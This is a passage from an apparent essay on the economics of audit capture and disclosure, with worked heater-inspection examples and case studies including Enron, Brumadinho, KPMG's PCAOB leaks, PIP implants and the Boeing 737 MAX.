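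Let half of all utilities have good conditions, and let the agency find proof of the true conditions 60% of the time. Proof of good conditions then turns up in 30% of cases. In another 20% conditions are good but the agency finds nothing, and in another 20% they are bad and it finds nothing. Counting rents, rewards and lost savings, Congress loses on average:

Target of 300: 0.2 × 75 + 0.3 × 37.5 = 26.25

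Target of 400: 0.2 × 25 + 0.3 × 12.5 + 0.2 × 25 = 13.75

Congress would prefer the easier target even if the agency were honest and needed no reward, but the gain would be 5 instead of 12.5. The threat of capture strengthens the case for what economists call low-powered incentives, under which a firm keeps little of what it saves. At the extreme, Congress refunds all costs, which leaves the utility with nothing to hide but also no reason to cut costs.

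Laffont and Tirole conclude that governments respond to the danger of capture by reducing what interest groups have at stake. When customers lobby the agency, for example, it may be best to make a firm charge the same price for several products, which removes the agency's power to favour one group of buyers over another. They also find that an interest group has more power when it benefits from Congress's ignorance, because an agency that can hide evidence but not invent it has more to offer such a group.

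A safety regulator faces a similar choice over how much discretion to allow. Suppose an agency may waive a test that costs 100 and is unnecessary for half of the heater companies that apply. A wrongful waiver does harm worth 300. Banning waivers wastes 100 on half of the applicants, or 50 on average. A captured agency waives the test for everyone, which does a net harm of 200 on the other half, or 100 on average. A ban is therefore better here only if the chance of capture is above one half. A fixed rule also prevents the agency from responding to dangers the rule's writers did not foresee, and it gives companies a reason to lobby those writers instead.

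*The politics of government decision making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1989) compares two mandates for a regulator and finds that which is better depends on how wasteful collusion is and how well watchdogs supervise the regulator.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated several years of profits. It had told shareholders that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work in 2000. Andersen's worldwide revenue was about $9 billion, so Enron supplied well under 1% of it, and DeAngelo's argument about size would predict an honest audit. But Enron was a huge client for Andersen's Houston office, where the partner in charge of the audit worked.

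An internal Andersen email of February 2001 summarises a meeting of senior partners about whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed how aggressively Enron structured its deals, thought its fees might reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. Carl Bass, a technical specialist at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's accounting. Enron complained about him, and soon after the meeting Andersen removed him from work on Enron. The 2002 Powers report, from an inquiry by Enron's own board, found that Andersen had also charged $5.7 million for advice on some of the partnerships at the centre of the scandal.

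The email shows that the partners were thinking about future fees, but not that the fees changed their judgement, since they raised the subject while discussing whether outsiders might doubt their independence. Bass's removal is stronger evidence, because it shows that the client could affect who judged its accounts. Neither document records an exchange of money for a particular opinion. The effects of audit fees and consulting fees also cannot be separated in this case, because the two were almost equal and either would have been worth protecting. Andersen said that Enron had withheld important information from it.

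The criminal case did not settle why Andersen approved Enron's accounts, because the charge was obstruction of justice. Andersen's staff had destroyed Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm in 2002. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge's instructions had allowed the jury to convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong.

### TÜV SÜD and the Brumadinho dam

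The dam at Brumadinho in Brazil held waste from an iron-ore mine owned by the company Vale. It collapsed on 25 January 2019 and killed 270 people, or 272 counting two unborn children. Four months earlier, the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, one of Germany's TÜV inspection companies, had declared the dam stable. An outside auditor must issue such a declaration twice a year, and operations have to stop without it, according to Último Segundo's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026).

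The declaration rested on a safety factor of 1.09, according to Folhapress' *Ação civil na Alemanha contra empresa ligada a Brumadinho tem novas audiências* (2026). A safety factor is the ratio of a structure's strength to the load on it, so the engineers had calculated a margin of 9%. People suing TÜV SÜD say it applied standards below international ones. They also cite internal documents from May 2018 in which employees reportedly warned that TÜV SÜD could lose contracts with Vale if it refused the declaration, according to Estado de Minas' *Brumadinho* (2026). State prosecutors say emails from the same month suggest that Brazilian employees and a German manager knew the dam was unstable and gave in to pressure from Vale.

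TÜV SÜD replies that the dam was stable when its subsidiary issued the declarations, that these complied with Brazilian law and technical standards, and that a government inspection in November 2018 found no safety problems. It also says that it played no part in the declarations itself and that nobody has conclusively shown that they caused the collapse.

If the documents mean what the claimants say, they are the clearest evidence of fee pressure in the three cases, because they link a refusal directly to lost business. They would also rule out unconscious bias as an explanation for anyone who privately believed the dam was unsafe. Whether the pressure amounted to collusion depends on what Vale said. Making future contracts conditional on a signature would be offering a side deal, while an engineer's own worry about losing those contracts is a form of influence. The engineers may also have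 honestly believed that 1.09 was enough, and a technical expert is to advise the Munich court on whether it was.

Vale has faced its own accusations of misleading auditors and investors. The SEC (2022), the American securities regulator, alleged that Vale manipulated dam safety audits starting in 2016 and obtained fraudulent stability certificates. NYU SEED, a database of enforcement actions, records that the case ended in March 2023 with $55.9 million in penalties and repayments. If Vale did mislead its auditors, its concealment was part of the failure.

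No court had ruled on TÜV SÜD's responsibility by December 2026. In the Munich civil case, 1,456 relatives and survivors and two municipalities are claiming more than €600 million. The court began hearing engineers from TÜV SÜD on 2 December 2026, and Último Segundo expects a ruling in 2027. Folhapress reports that a separate criminal investigation in Munich may run out of time.

In Brazil, a criminal court opened hearings in February 2026 and has scheduled 76 sessions, the last in May 2027, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Justiça inicia audiências sobre rompimento de barragem em Brumadinho* (2026). The defendants are sixteen people and the two companies. Engineers from both companies asked the Superior Court of Justice to end the case against them, arguing that a police report had changed the explanation of the collapse. The report blamed drilling that injected water into the dam, whereas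 the original charges had named no trigger. Gazeta's *STJ mantém ações contra funcionários por rompimento da barragem em Brumadinho* reports that the court unanimously refused in June 2026. The judge who led the case said long neglect and a final trigger could both have contributed.

### KPMG and the audit regulator

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the work of American audit firms, so in this case the auditor, KPMG, was the one being inspected. The SEC's *Order Instituting Public Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2018), the main account of the case, sets out allegations against five former employees of KPMG and the PCAOB. In its 2013 inspections, the PCAOB had found faults in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it examined (46%), up from 34% the year before. KPMG then recruited an official from the team that inspected it. He allegedly brought confidential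 files with him, including the list of KPMG audits the PCAOB planned to inspect in 2015.

A second PCAOB employee allegedly sent him confidential information while she was looking for a job at KPMG, which hired her that summer. In March 2016 a third employee, whom the PCAOB had just passed over for promotion, phoned her and read out the names of twelve KPMG clients due for inspection. KPMG had already issued its reports on those clients, but staff could still open the files behind them because its policy allowed 45 days to assemble each file, generally only for clerical work. According to the SEC, three senior partners agreed to have colleagues re-examine the files on seven banks, and the group suggested changes that might prevent the PCAOB from finding faults.

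Nobody in this account suppressed a finding. The leaks let KPMG prepare the files that inspectors were about to open, so a good result would have been weaker evidence of the quality of the rest of its work. The PCAOB as an institution does not look captured, given how many faults it had found. Its strictness probably made the leaked list so valuable to KPMG, much as a larger rent makes silence more valuable in Laffont and Tirole's model.

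The employees' motives seem to have differed. The second was looking for a job, which fits a side deal but also fits doing favours in the hope of being hired. The third was angry about his promotion and friendly with a former colleague, and the SEC says that he was seeking a job at KPMG by the time of further leaks in 2017. The first already had his job, and he shared the files partly because he felt insecure in it and wanted to look like a team player. The revolving door can therefore affect people after they have gone through it as well as before.

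A jury convicted one KPMG partner and the third PCAOB employee of wire fraud and conspiracy in March 2019, but Compliance Week reports that it acquitted both of conspiring to defraud the government. The convictions depended on treating the inspection plans as property. King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* explains that the government conceded its evidence was insufficient after an appeals court ruled in another case that advance information about a regulator's plans is not property. The courts threw out all six convictions in the affair, including those of four people who had pleaded guilty.

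A lawyer for the convicted partner told Bloomberg Government that his client "never committed a crime". KPMG had settled with the SEC in June 2019, paying $50 million and admitting the facts in the SEC's order against the firm. The reversals depended on the legal meaning of property, so they do not cast doubt on whether the leaks happened. It remains uncertain whether anyone at KPMG promised a job in return for the leaks.

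## What the firm never shows the auditor

Even an honest auditor has to get its evidence from the firm it is examining, which Stein and colleagues call a perennial problem of auditing. Outside evaluators of AI have the same problem when developers limit what they may see. An auditor cannot report a fault it never finds, even if it would be rewarded for doing so.

### Why silence should count against the firm

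Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives a well-known argument that hiding bad news should not work. His example is a seller of boxes of apples. Everyone knows that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. The seller can say as little as he likes but cannot lie, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards. If he says nothing, the buyer can assume that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". By the same reasoning, "at least six" must mean exactly six. Any seller with apples in the box therefore does best to reveal how many there are. Economists call this result unravelling.

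In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for what he called persuasion games, in which an interested party chooses which evidence to show a decision-maker. One of his examples is a regulated firm and its regulator. If the regulator can tell that something is missing, it should assume the worst, so the firm does best to disclose everything. If a heater company refuses to hand over its cold-weather results, for example, the inspector should assume that the valve stuck. Inspectors are also in a stronger position than shoppers because they can withhold the certificate until the results arrive.

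The argument requires that the firm cannot lie, that disclosure is free, and that the other side knows the firm has the information and is sceptical when the firm withholds it. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this scepticism in a laboratory experiment in which one player saw a secret number and could either show it or stay silent. The other players guessed too high after a silence, so players with low numbers gained by staying silent.

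Disclosure can be costly for a firm, for example if it reveals a trade secret. But *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) points out that these costs prevent unravelling only if they outweigh the benefits of disclosure. A firm that cannot sell its product without a certificate has a lot to gain from disclosure, so cost alone is usually a poor reason to withhold information.

### Silence that could mean ignorance

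Unravelling can fail if the auditor does not know whether the firm has any results, a case that Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, analysed for company managers. Suppose that 20% of heater companies have a bad valve and that half of all companies have run a cold-weather test. Companies that passed the test publish the result, and companies that failed say nothing. Out of 100 companies, 40 publish a pass and 60 are silent. The silent group consists of 50 companies that never ran the test, ten of which have bad valves, and ten that ran it and failed. A silent company therefore has a bad valve with a probability of 20/60, or 33%. In general, if b is the share of bad valves and t is the share of companies that ran the test,

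Chance of a bad valve after silence = b / (b + (1 − t) × (1 − b))

The chance that a company reporting no test result has a dangerous valve is 71% if nine companies in ten run the test and 100% if all of them do. When only half do, the chance is one in three, and a company that knows its valve is dangerous looks no riskier than the forty companies with good but untested valves.

A firm can also hide a bad result if its test is sometimes inconclusive. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller who learns that his product is bad stays silent, and buyers cannot tell him from a seller whose test was inconclusive. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) explains that such failures occur because a sender cannot prove that it has no more evidence. An inspector can remove this excuse by requiring a cold-weather test, for example, before certifying the product, but only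 if he knows that cold weather matters.

### Questions the auditor does not know to ask

Grossman recognised this limit in a footnote. He argued that a buyer who cares about a few specific facts can ask for them, but that a law requiring disclosure seems useful when a buyer "literally has no idea of what to ask". His example is a house, which can have too many possible defects for the buyer to ask about each one.

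A firm may also stay silent to avoid giving people the idea that a danger exists. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) models a monopoly with some customers who are unaware that its product could have harmful effects. The more unaware customers there are, the less likely the firm is to disclose anything. An auditor who has never heard of a component is similar to these customers, because even a reassuring statement about the component would prompt the auditor to look at it.

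Grossman also argued that under a legal duty to disclose everything relevant, sellers who fear lawsuits may hand over so much irrelevant material that buyers cannot find what matters. Milgrom modelled a buyer who can take in only some of the seller's results, and found an equilibrium in which the seller always shows the most favourable ones.

Suppose a valve sticks in one trial out of four. Five trials would all go well only 24% of the time, but a company that runs twenty trials will almost always have five good ones to show. Milgrom's buyer knows how many results exist and discounts the good ones accordingly. An inspector who thinks the company ran only five trials will be far too confident in the valve.

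Auditors also need to know when the firm obtained each result. In *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026), a sender with dated evidence reveals bad news only once it is too old to lower anyone's opinion of the current situation. If the evidence has no date, the sender may save good news for later, when it will still look recent.

Firms often choose the test as well. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) concludes that when they do, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market, and that a higher certification standard could make the results more informative.

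### Choosing not to know

A company can also avoid having bad news by not running the test. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that a duty to disclose can cause this. In their model, a seller tests and discloses the results if disclosure is voluntary, but may choose not to test if disclosure is mandatory.

Suppose a company would earn 100 if buyers were sure its valve was good, 0 if they were sure it was bad, and 80 if they thought it had an 80% chance of being good. The company does not know whether the valve is good, and a test costs 5. If it tests and has to publish the result, it will earn 100 four times out of five and nothing otherwise. That averages 80, or 75 after paying for the test, so it does better not to test.

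Now suppose companies may keep a failed test secret. As long as other companies do not test, a pass raises a company's earnings from 80 to 100 and a secret failure leaves them at 80, so the test is worth 16 on average and costs 5. Every company therefore tests, buyers realise that silence means failure, and all the results become known. Each company then earns 75 on average, but one that refused to test would earn nothing.

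This result depends on every firm finding it worthwhile to test. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, let the cost of testing differ between firms. If half of the heater companies would have to pay 90 for a test, they will not run it, and the ten companies that failed can stay silent and be mistaken for companies that never tested. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, because a duty to disclose makes firms reveal more of what they know but also leads them to find out less. Some firms in their model still test under the duty, because a firm can profit from adjusting its price to the result. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, had been more favourable to mandatory disclosure for sellers, arguing that voluntary disclosure gives people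 too much reason to acquire information.

Polinsky and Shavell agree that mandatory disclosure would be better if the government could perfectly control what firms test, but regulators do not know enough to do this. American rules required bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test for flame resistance but not for toxic smoke. A certifier that requires a list of tests has the same problem, and a company that suspects a danger outside the list has little reason to investigate it.

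### Hiding a fault or buying silence

A company with a known fault may be able to choose between hiding it and bribing the auditor. Heyes (1994) cites several earlier papers that treat concealment as an expense for firms, so a company can compare the costs of the two methods. Suppose again that a report of a bad valve would cost the company 100 and that half of any bribe is wasted. The inspector will find the valve unless the company hides it. Hiding it costs 40 and fails one time in five.

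| Inspector's reward for reporting | Bribe needed | The company's cheapest choice | Average cost to the company | Bad valves reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | Bribe the inspector | 40 | None |
| 40 | 80 | Hide the valve, and bribe the inspector if he finds it | 56 | None |
| 50 | 100, which saves nothing | Hide the valve | 60 | One in five |

The company switches to hiding when the reward passes 25. At a reward of 50, the inspector is completely honest, but four out of five bad valves still get a certificate. An oversight body that looked only for bribes would think it had solved the problem. The higher reward still does some good, because it raises the cost of having a bad valve from 40 to 60. A company that could fit a safe valve for an extra 50 would now do so.

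A larger penalty for a bad report also makes hiding more attractive. If the report cost the company 200 instead of 100, it would be willing to spend twice as much on concealment. A larger penalty should therefore come with measures that make hiding harder, such as unannounced visits.

Bribery sometimes makes concealment easier or more common instead of replacing it. A corrupt inspector can sell a firm a warning of a surprise visit, which gives it time to hide problems, and the leaks to KPMG gave it a similar chance to prepare. *Bribery, Secrecy, and Communication* (2025) describes how firms in Tajikistan conceal money from officials who would otherwise demand larger bribes. Those firms might have less reason to hide anything if the officials were honest. The substitution in the table is therefore most likely when the firm has a real fault to hide and the inspector does not extort money.

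Hiding a fault from an auditor often involves more people than bribing the auditor does. Engineers, buyers and factory workers may all know about the fault, and any of them could become a whistleblower.

### PIP and TÜV Rheinland

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants until March 2010, when French inspectors found that it was using a silicone gel it had never declared. PIP made the gel itself from industrial silicone, which was much cheaper than the approved medical gel. About 400,000 women worldwide had received its implants. A British expert group led by Bruce Keogh reported in 2012 that PIP's implants were two to six times as likely to rupture or leak as other brands, although it found no evidence of a higher risk of long-term illness.

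Under EU law, the manufacturer chose and paid a private "notified body" to assess it. In 1997, PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a different company from TÜV SÜD. TÜV Rheinland examined PIP's quality system and its design file, which described the approved gel. According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never tested the implants or read PIP's business records. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that he had ordered his staff to hide the truth from TÜV Rheinland. They had time to do so because they knew when each visit was coming. A court in Marseille convicted Mas of aggravated fraud in 2013.

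PIP broke Grossman's rule against lying, but outsiders could have checked the fact it lied about. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who sued TÜV Rheinland, argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved gel. The Court of Justice ruled in her case that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But the body must take all the steps necessary to carry out its duties if there is evidence that a device may not meet the requirements. The Court left the question of when patients can claim compensation to national law.

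Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017. In 2020 it accepted, in a case brought by a health insurer, that notified bodies can in principle be liable to patients, and it sent the case back to a lower court. In France, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, but an appeals court reversed that judgment in 2015. France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. TÜV Rheinland has maintained that it followed the rules and that PIP deceived it.

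Under the Court of Justice's test, an auditor has a duty to investigate only when it has evidence of a problem, so it may prefer not to find any. EU rules adopted in 2017 reduced this risk by requiring notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years.

The case also shows a limit to Grossman's other solution, in which the seller guarantees the product when buyers cannot verify its quality. PIP went into liquidation in 2010, so a guarantee from PIP would have been worth very little to the patients.

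### Boeing and delegated certification

The Boeing 737 MAX had a flight-control system called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Faulty sensor readings activated it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in 2017.

The FAA delegates much of its certification work to employees of the manufacturer, known as authorized representatives. They act for the FAA but remain on the manufacturer's payroll, so the auditor is part of the firm. This gives the FAA access to expertise it lacks, but the FAA also relies on these employees to report bad news about their own employer.

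The final report of the House of Representatives' transportation committee, published in September 2020, examined what Boeing's authorized representatives told the FAA. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and he judged the result catastrophic. At least four authorized representatives knew about this test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2013, Boeing staff discussed presenting MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. An authorized representative agreed to the plan. The plan resembles the behavior in Li and colleagues' model, in which a firm avoids drawing attention to a possible danger.

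Boeing had a financial reason to avoid simulator training for MAX pilots, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the training was needed. The authorized representatives who did the FAA's work also reported pressure. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of those who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

A separate failure involved the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. Boeing had designed MCAS for high speeds and later extended it to low speeds. In a January 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had learned of the change in November 2016 and deceived the group about it. The group left MCAS out of its report on training, and pilots' manuals did not mention it. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. The same agreement says that other Boeing employees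 had told FAA airworthiness staff about the change, so one part of the FAA had information that the training group needed.

The chief technical pilot had not known about the change either until he saw it in a simulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Prosecutors charged him with fraud for staying silent afterwards, and his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him. A jury acquitted him in March 2022. If the FAA had asked him about low speeds before November 2016, he could have given a wrong answer that he believed was true.

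In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command, so the FAA no longer has to know what to ask. But this requirement works only if the manufacturer's employees who deal with the FAA know what its engineers have changed.

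## Why the same audit system can be honest or corrupt

A bribe or a hidden fault involves one firm and one auditor, but the amount of corruption often differs between professions and countries whose rules look similar. Economists tend to explain this by saying that corruption has "multiple equilibria", a phrase they use for two different claims. Some mean that honesty and corruption arise under different conditions, so that a new fine or fee can turn an honest market into a corrupt one. Others mean that both can last under the same conditions, because each auditor does best by behaving as the others do. An oversight body has to change the conditions permanently if they are causing the corruption, but a temporary effort may be enough if auditors are only following one another.

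### An auditor who shares the firm's profit

*Firm Corruption in the Presence of an Auditor* (Dietrich, McHardy and Sharma, 2016) models a company that buys advice from its own auditor. A more profitable company buys more advice, so the auditor in effect earns a share of the company's profit, including any profit from wrongdoing. The company first decides whether to take a corrupt opportunity. The auditor always notices if it does, and either reports the company or covers up for it. If the auditor reports it, the company is certain to be fined. If the auditor covers up, the oversight body may still find out and fine them both.

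Suppose a heater company can gain 30 by fitting a bad valve. The company is fined 40 if the valve is exposed, and the auditor is fined 30 if caught covering it up. The auditor earns 10% of the company's profit, the oversight body discovers one cover-up in ten, and covering up costs the auditor 1 in extra work. If the auditor reports the valve, the company loses 40 and the auditor's share of that loss is 4. If the auditor covers up, the company pays the fine only one time in ten, or 4 on average, and the auditor's share is 0.4. Covering up therefore saves the auditor 3.6 but costs 4, made up of 1 in work and an average of 3 in fines, so the auditor would report the valve. The company foresees this and fits a safe one, because a certain fine of 40 outweighs a gain of 30.

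In general, the auditor covers up if

profit share × (1 − chance of detection) × company's fine > cost of covering up + chance of detection × auditor's fine

The company then compares its gain with the fine it expects, which is the full amount if the auditor would report the company and a tenth of that if the auditor would cover up.

If the oversight body raises the company's fine from 40 to 50, covering up saves the auditor 4.5 and still costs 4, so the auditor starts covering up. The company then pays only 5 on average for a gain of 30, so it fits the bad valve. The higher fine has made an honest market corrupt because it gave the auditor more to lose from reporting its client.

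| Company's fine | What the auditor would do | What the company does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30 | Report | Fits the bad valve and pays the fine | Corruption attempted but exposed |
| 30 to 44.4 | Report | Fits a safe valve | Honesty |
| 44.4 to 300 | Cover up | Fits the bad valve | Joint corruption |
| Above 300 | Cover up | Fits a safe valve | Honesty |

Each row has a single outcome. The paper's abstract mentions "a multiplicity of equilibria", but in an earlier version, *Firm corruption in the presence of an auditor* (Dietrich, McHardy and Sharma, 2010), the same conditions allow two outcomes only at an exact tie, such as when covering up and reporting pay the auditor equally well. Two heater markets that behave differently in this model must differ in their fines, their fees, the chance of detection or the size of the temptation. If the oversight body raises a fine and later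 reverses the increase, behaviour returns to what it was.

### Which penalties work

Dietrich and colleagues conclude that reducing the penalty on corrupt firms may make auditing more effective. In the example, cutting the company's fine from 50 to 40 does restore honesty, but other changes would also work and may be better. With the company's fine still at 50, the auditor would report the company if the auditor's own fine rose from 30 to anything above 35, or if the chance of detection rose slightly. At 12% instead of 10%, covering up saves the auditor 4.4 and costs 4.6. A small improvement in detection can achieve what would otherwise take a company fine of more than 300. In practice, it is probably best to raise the two fines together.

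Neither detection nor the auditor's fine can deter a company that profits even when it is exposed. Suppose the bad valve brings in 45 and the company's fine is 40. The company keeps 5 after paying the fine, so it fits the bad valve in the heater whatever the auditor does. The auditor's fine only determines whether the valve is reported. The auditor reports the valve if this fine is above 26 and covers it up if the fine is below 26.

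Fining the company more than it gains can also backfire. With the auditor's fine at 30, raising the company's fine from 40 to 50 would lead the auditor to hide a bad valve it would otherwise have reported. Confiscating the company's gain of 45 on top of the original fine of 40 would have the same effect, since a report would then cost the company 85. The auditor's fine would have to exceed 66.5 to keep the auditor honest.

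Reducing the possible gain from fraud is not always safer either. The paper's model assumes that larger frauds are more likely to be detected because they are more conspicuous. Suppose both fines are at the levels that led to joint corruption, 50 and 30. If a fraud is worth 60 and the oversight body has a one in five chance of discovering it, the auditor reports it, and the company commits it anyway and pays the fine. If a new rule halves the possible gain to 30, and with it the chance of discovery to one in ten, the auditor covers up the fraud instead. An oversight body will seldom know how the chance of detection varies with the size of the fraud, and without knowing this it can't foresee such reversals.

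### How fragile the honest outcome is

At a company fine of 40, the auditor reports the bad valve only because covering up would leave it 0.4 worse off. The company can easily make up that difference by buying more advice. If a company with an honest profit of 100 raises the auditor's share from 10% to 12%, covering up saves the auditor 4.32 and costs it 4. The company then keeps 88% of an average profit of 126, or about 111, instead of the 90 it kept before. Dietrich and colleagues show that companies can profitably win over an honest auditor in this way, and they treat the extra consulting fee as a kind of bribe.

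They also assume that a company will not dismiss an auditor for refusing to cooperate, because the dismissal would make the corruption public. But publicity is a weak deterrent once the auditor has reported the company, because there is nothing left to hide. The company could also quietly cut the auditor's consulting contract, as Coffee noted. In the example, any loss of future income above 0.4 would make the auditor cover up.

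The 10% share is a simplification, since companies don't normally pay their auditors a fixed percentage of profit. If the audit fee is fixed and the auditor sells nothing else, a fine on the company doesn't reduce the auditor's income, and the perverse effect disappears. The model is therefore more of a warning about consulting, or about clients so important that their losses hurt the auditor too, than a general argument against heavy fines.

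### When many auditors collude at once

Two outcomes can coexist under identical conditions if one auditor's collusion makes it safer for others to collude. Imagine 100 auditors, each of whom could gain 20 a year by colluding with a client. The oversight body can catch ten colluders a year, and it fines each of them 100. If ten or fewer auditors collude, it catches them all. If n auditors collude and n is more than ten, each of them pays on average

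100 × 10 / n = 1,000 / n

This is less than the gain of 20 only if more than 50 auditors collude.

| Auditors who collude | Chance that the oversight body catches each one | Average fine | Net gain from colluding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100 | −80 |
| 25 | 40% | 40 | −20 |
| 50 | 20% | 20 | 0 |
| 75 | 13% | 13 | 7 |
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 10 |

If nobody colludes, an auditor who starts will certainly get caught and lose 80. If everybody colludes, an auditor who stops gives up 10 a year and gains nothing. Both patterns are equilibria under the same fine, staff and temptation. Collusion spreads above the tipping point of 50 and dies out below it.

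In 1991, the economist Raaj Sah built a theory of crime on this kind of overstretched enforcement. According to Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1993), Sah assumed that the investigation budget hardly changes with the amount of crime, and that people learn their chances of punishment slowly, by watching what happens to their neighbours.

### Why a short crackdown can outperform a small rise in fines

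When all 100 auditors collude, raising the fine from 100 to 120 increases the average penalty from 10 to 12. Collusion is still profitable, so the auditors keep colluding even if the higher fine is permanent. The fine would have to exceed 200 to end the collusion on its own.

A crackdown can do it faster. If the oversight body borrows enough investigators to catch 30 colluders a year, the average penalty rises to 30 and collusion no longer pays for anyone. Auditors may take time to notice, so suppose 15 stop each year. After four years, only 40 still collude. The borrowed investigators are then no longer needed, because catching ten out of 40 gives an average penalty of 25, which is enough to make the rest stop too.

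The crackdown has to catch enough auditors each year and last long enough. Catching 15 a year would leave the average penalty at 15 and would never reduce collusion. Catching 30 a year but stopping after three years would leave 55 auditors colluding, so the average penalty would fall back to 18 and collusion would spread again. Permanently increasing the fine can still help by raising the tipping point. If the fine were 150, the tipping point would be 75, and two years of catching 30 a year would be enough.

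Kleiman and Kilmer (2009), in *The dynamics of deterrence*, make this argument for law enforcement in general. They show that raising the chance of punishment can reduce the total amount of punishment if offenders are responsive enough to threats. In the example, the four-year crackdown leads to 120 fines, and the last 40 colluders pay another 30 before they give up, for a total of 150. Without a crackdown, the oversight body fines ten auditors a year indefinitely, so the number of fines passes 150 after fifteen years.

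If an oversight body can't borrow investigators, it can concentrate the ones it has. Kleiman (2009), in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, calls this "dynamic concentration". For example, the body could announce that it will pursue only the 20 auditors in one city. If all of them collude, each has a 50% chance of paying the fine, so they are better off stopping. It can then move on to 20 auditors in the next city, as long as it goes back for anyone in the first who starts again. After three cities, only 40 colluders remain, which is below the tipping point. Kleiman's report for the US Justice Department, *When Brute Force Fails*, stresses that authorities should communicate such threats directly to offenders, who can't respond to a threat they haven't heard.

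If oversight concentrates on some cities first, auditors in the others can keep selling certificates undisturbed until their turn comes. This is a problem for safety certification because people will be using the products in the meantime. An oversight body might reasonably start with the most dangerous products, even if another order would reach the tipping point sooner.

### What has to be true for a market to tip

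The example assumes that the oversight body investigates only colluding auditors, perhaps because complaints and accidents lead it to them. If it had to choose ten auditors at random each year, a colluder would face a 10% chance of getting caught no matter what the others did. Collusion would always be profitable, so there would be no honest equilibrium, and a crackdown would reduce collusion only while it lasted.

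If a certified heater leaks carbon monoxide, investigators may look into whoever certified it, but many false safety certificates concern products that never fail visibly. Neither the auditor nor the firm has any reason to complain about a side deal that benefits both. An oversight body with few leads is therefore closer to inspecting at random, which would require a permanent increase in the number of inspections.

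The corrupt equilibrium also depends on the oversight body having a fixed capacity. If it always caught 30% of colluders, colluders would pay an average fine of 30, and collusion would be unprofitable however common it was. This is a good reason to let the body's budget grow with its caseload, but the budget often comes from a legislature, which may take years to respond.

A crackdown also won't help if auditors expect it to fail. Someone who has watched colleagues collude unpunished for ten years may treat the first few fines as bad luck. The assumption that 15 auditors a year change their minds is therefore crucial. If only five did, the crackdown would need to last more than ten years.

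### Corrupt colleagues and corrupt clients

Overstretched enforcement is not the only way in which collusion can spread. In the model of Andvig and Moene (1990), in *How corruption may corrupt*, as Tirole describes it, an official's cost of being corrupt falls as more colleagues become corrupt, because an official can bribe such colleagues not to report a side deal. Suppose a colleague at the same audit firm discovers half of all side deals. An honest colleague reports the deal, which costs the auditor 100, while a corrupt one accepts 10 to keep quiet. If s is the share of corrupt colleagues, the average cost of colluding is

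0.5 × [100 × (1 − s) + 10 × s] = 50 − 45 × s

With a gain of 20, collusion is worthwhile only if more than two-thirds of colleagues are corrupt. Again, the situation is stable if nobody is corrupt or if everybody is. But a reviewer from outside the firm, who has no side deals to protect, would be more useful here than extra investigators at the oversight body.

Corrupt managers may also prefer corrupt subordinates, who pass on part of the bribes they take and are unlikely to report anyone. Honest people then find it hard to get promoted, and the corruption persists even as staff change. Tirole infers that a campaign against corruption in such an organisation is likely to work best if it targets senior people.

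The firms that hire auditors can be part of the same feedback. In *Business culture and tax evasion*, Çule and Fulton (2009) study companies that cheat on their taxes and inspectors who take bribes. Both cheating and taking bribes become more acceptable as they become more common. Corrupt inspectors also earn more when more firms cheat, and cheating is safer when more inspectors are corrupt. Çule and Fulton find that, once cheating is widespread, heavier penalties or more audits can increase it. This may be because higher penalties let inspectors demand larger bribes, which leads more inspectors to take them.

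This has the same practical effect as the fine of 50 in the heater example, where a single auditor covered up to protect its share of one client's profit. But in Çule and Fulton's setting, the damage depends on how common cheating already is, so the same increase in penalties might work well in a mostly honest country.

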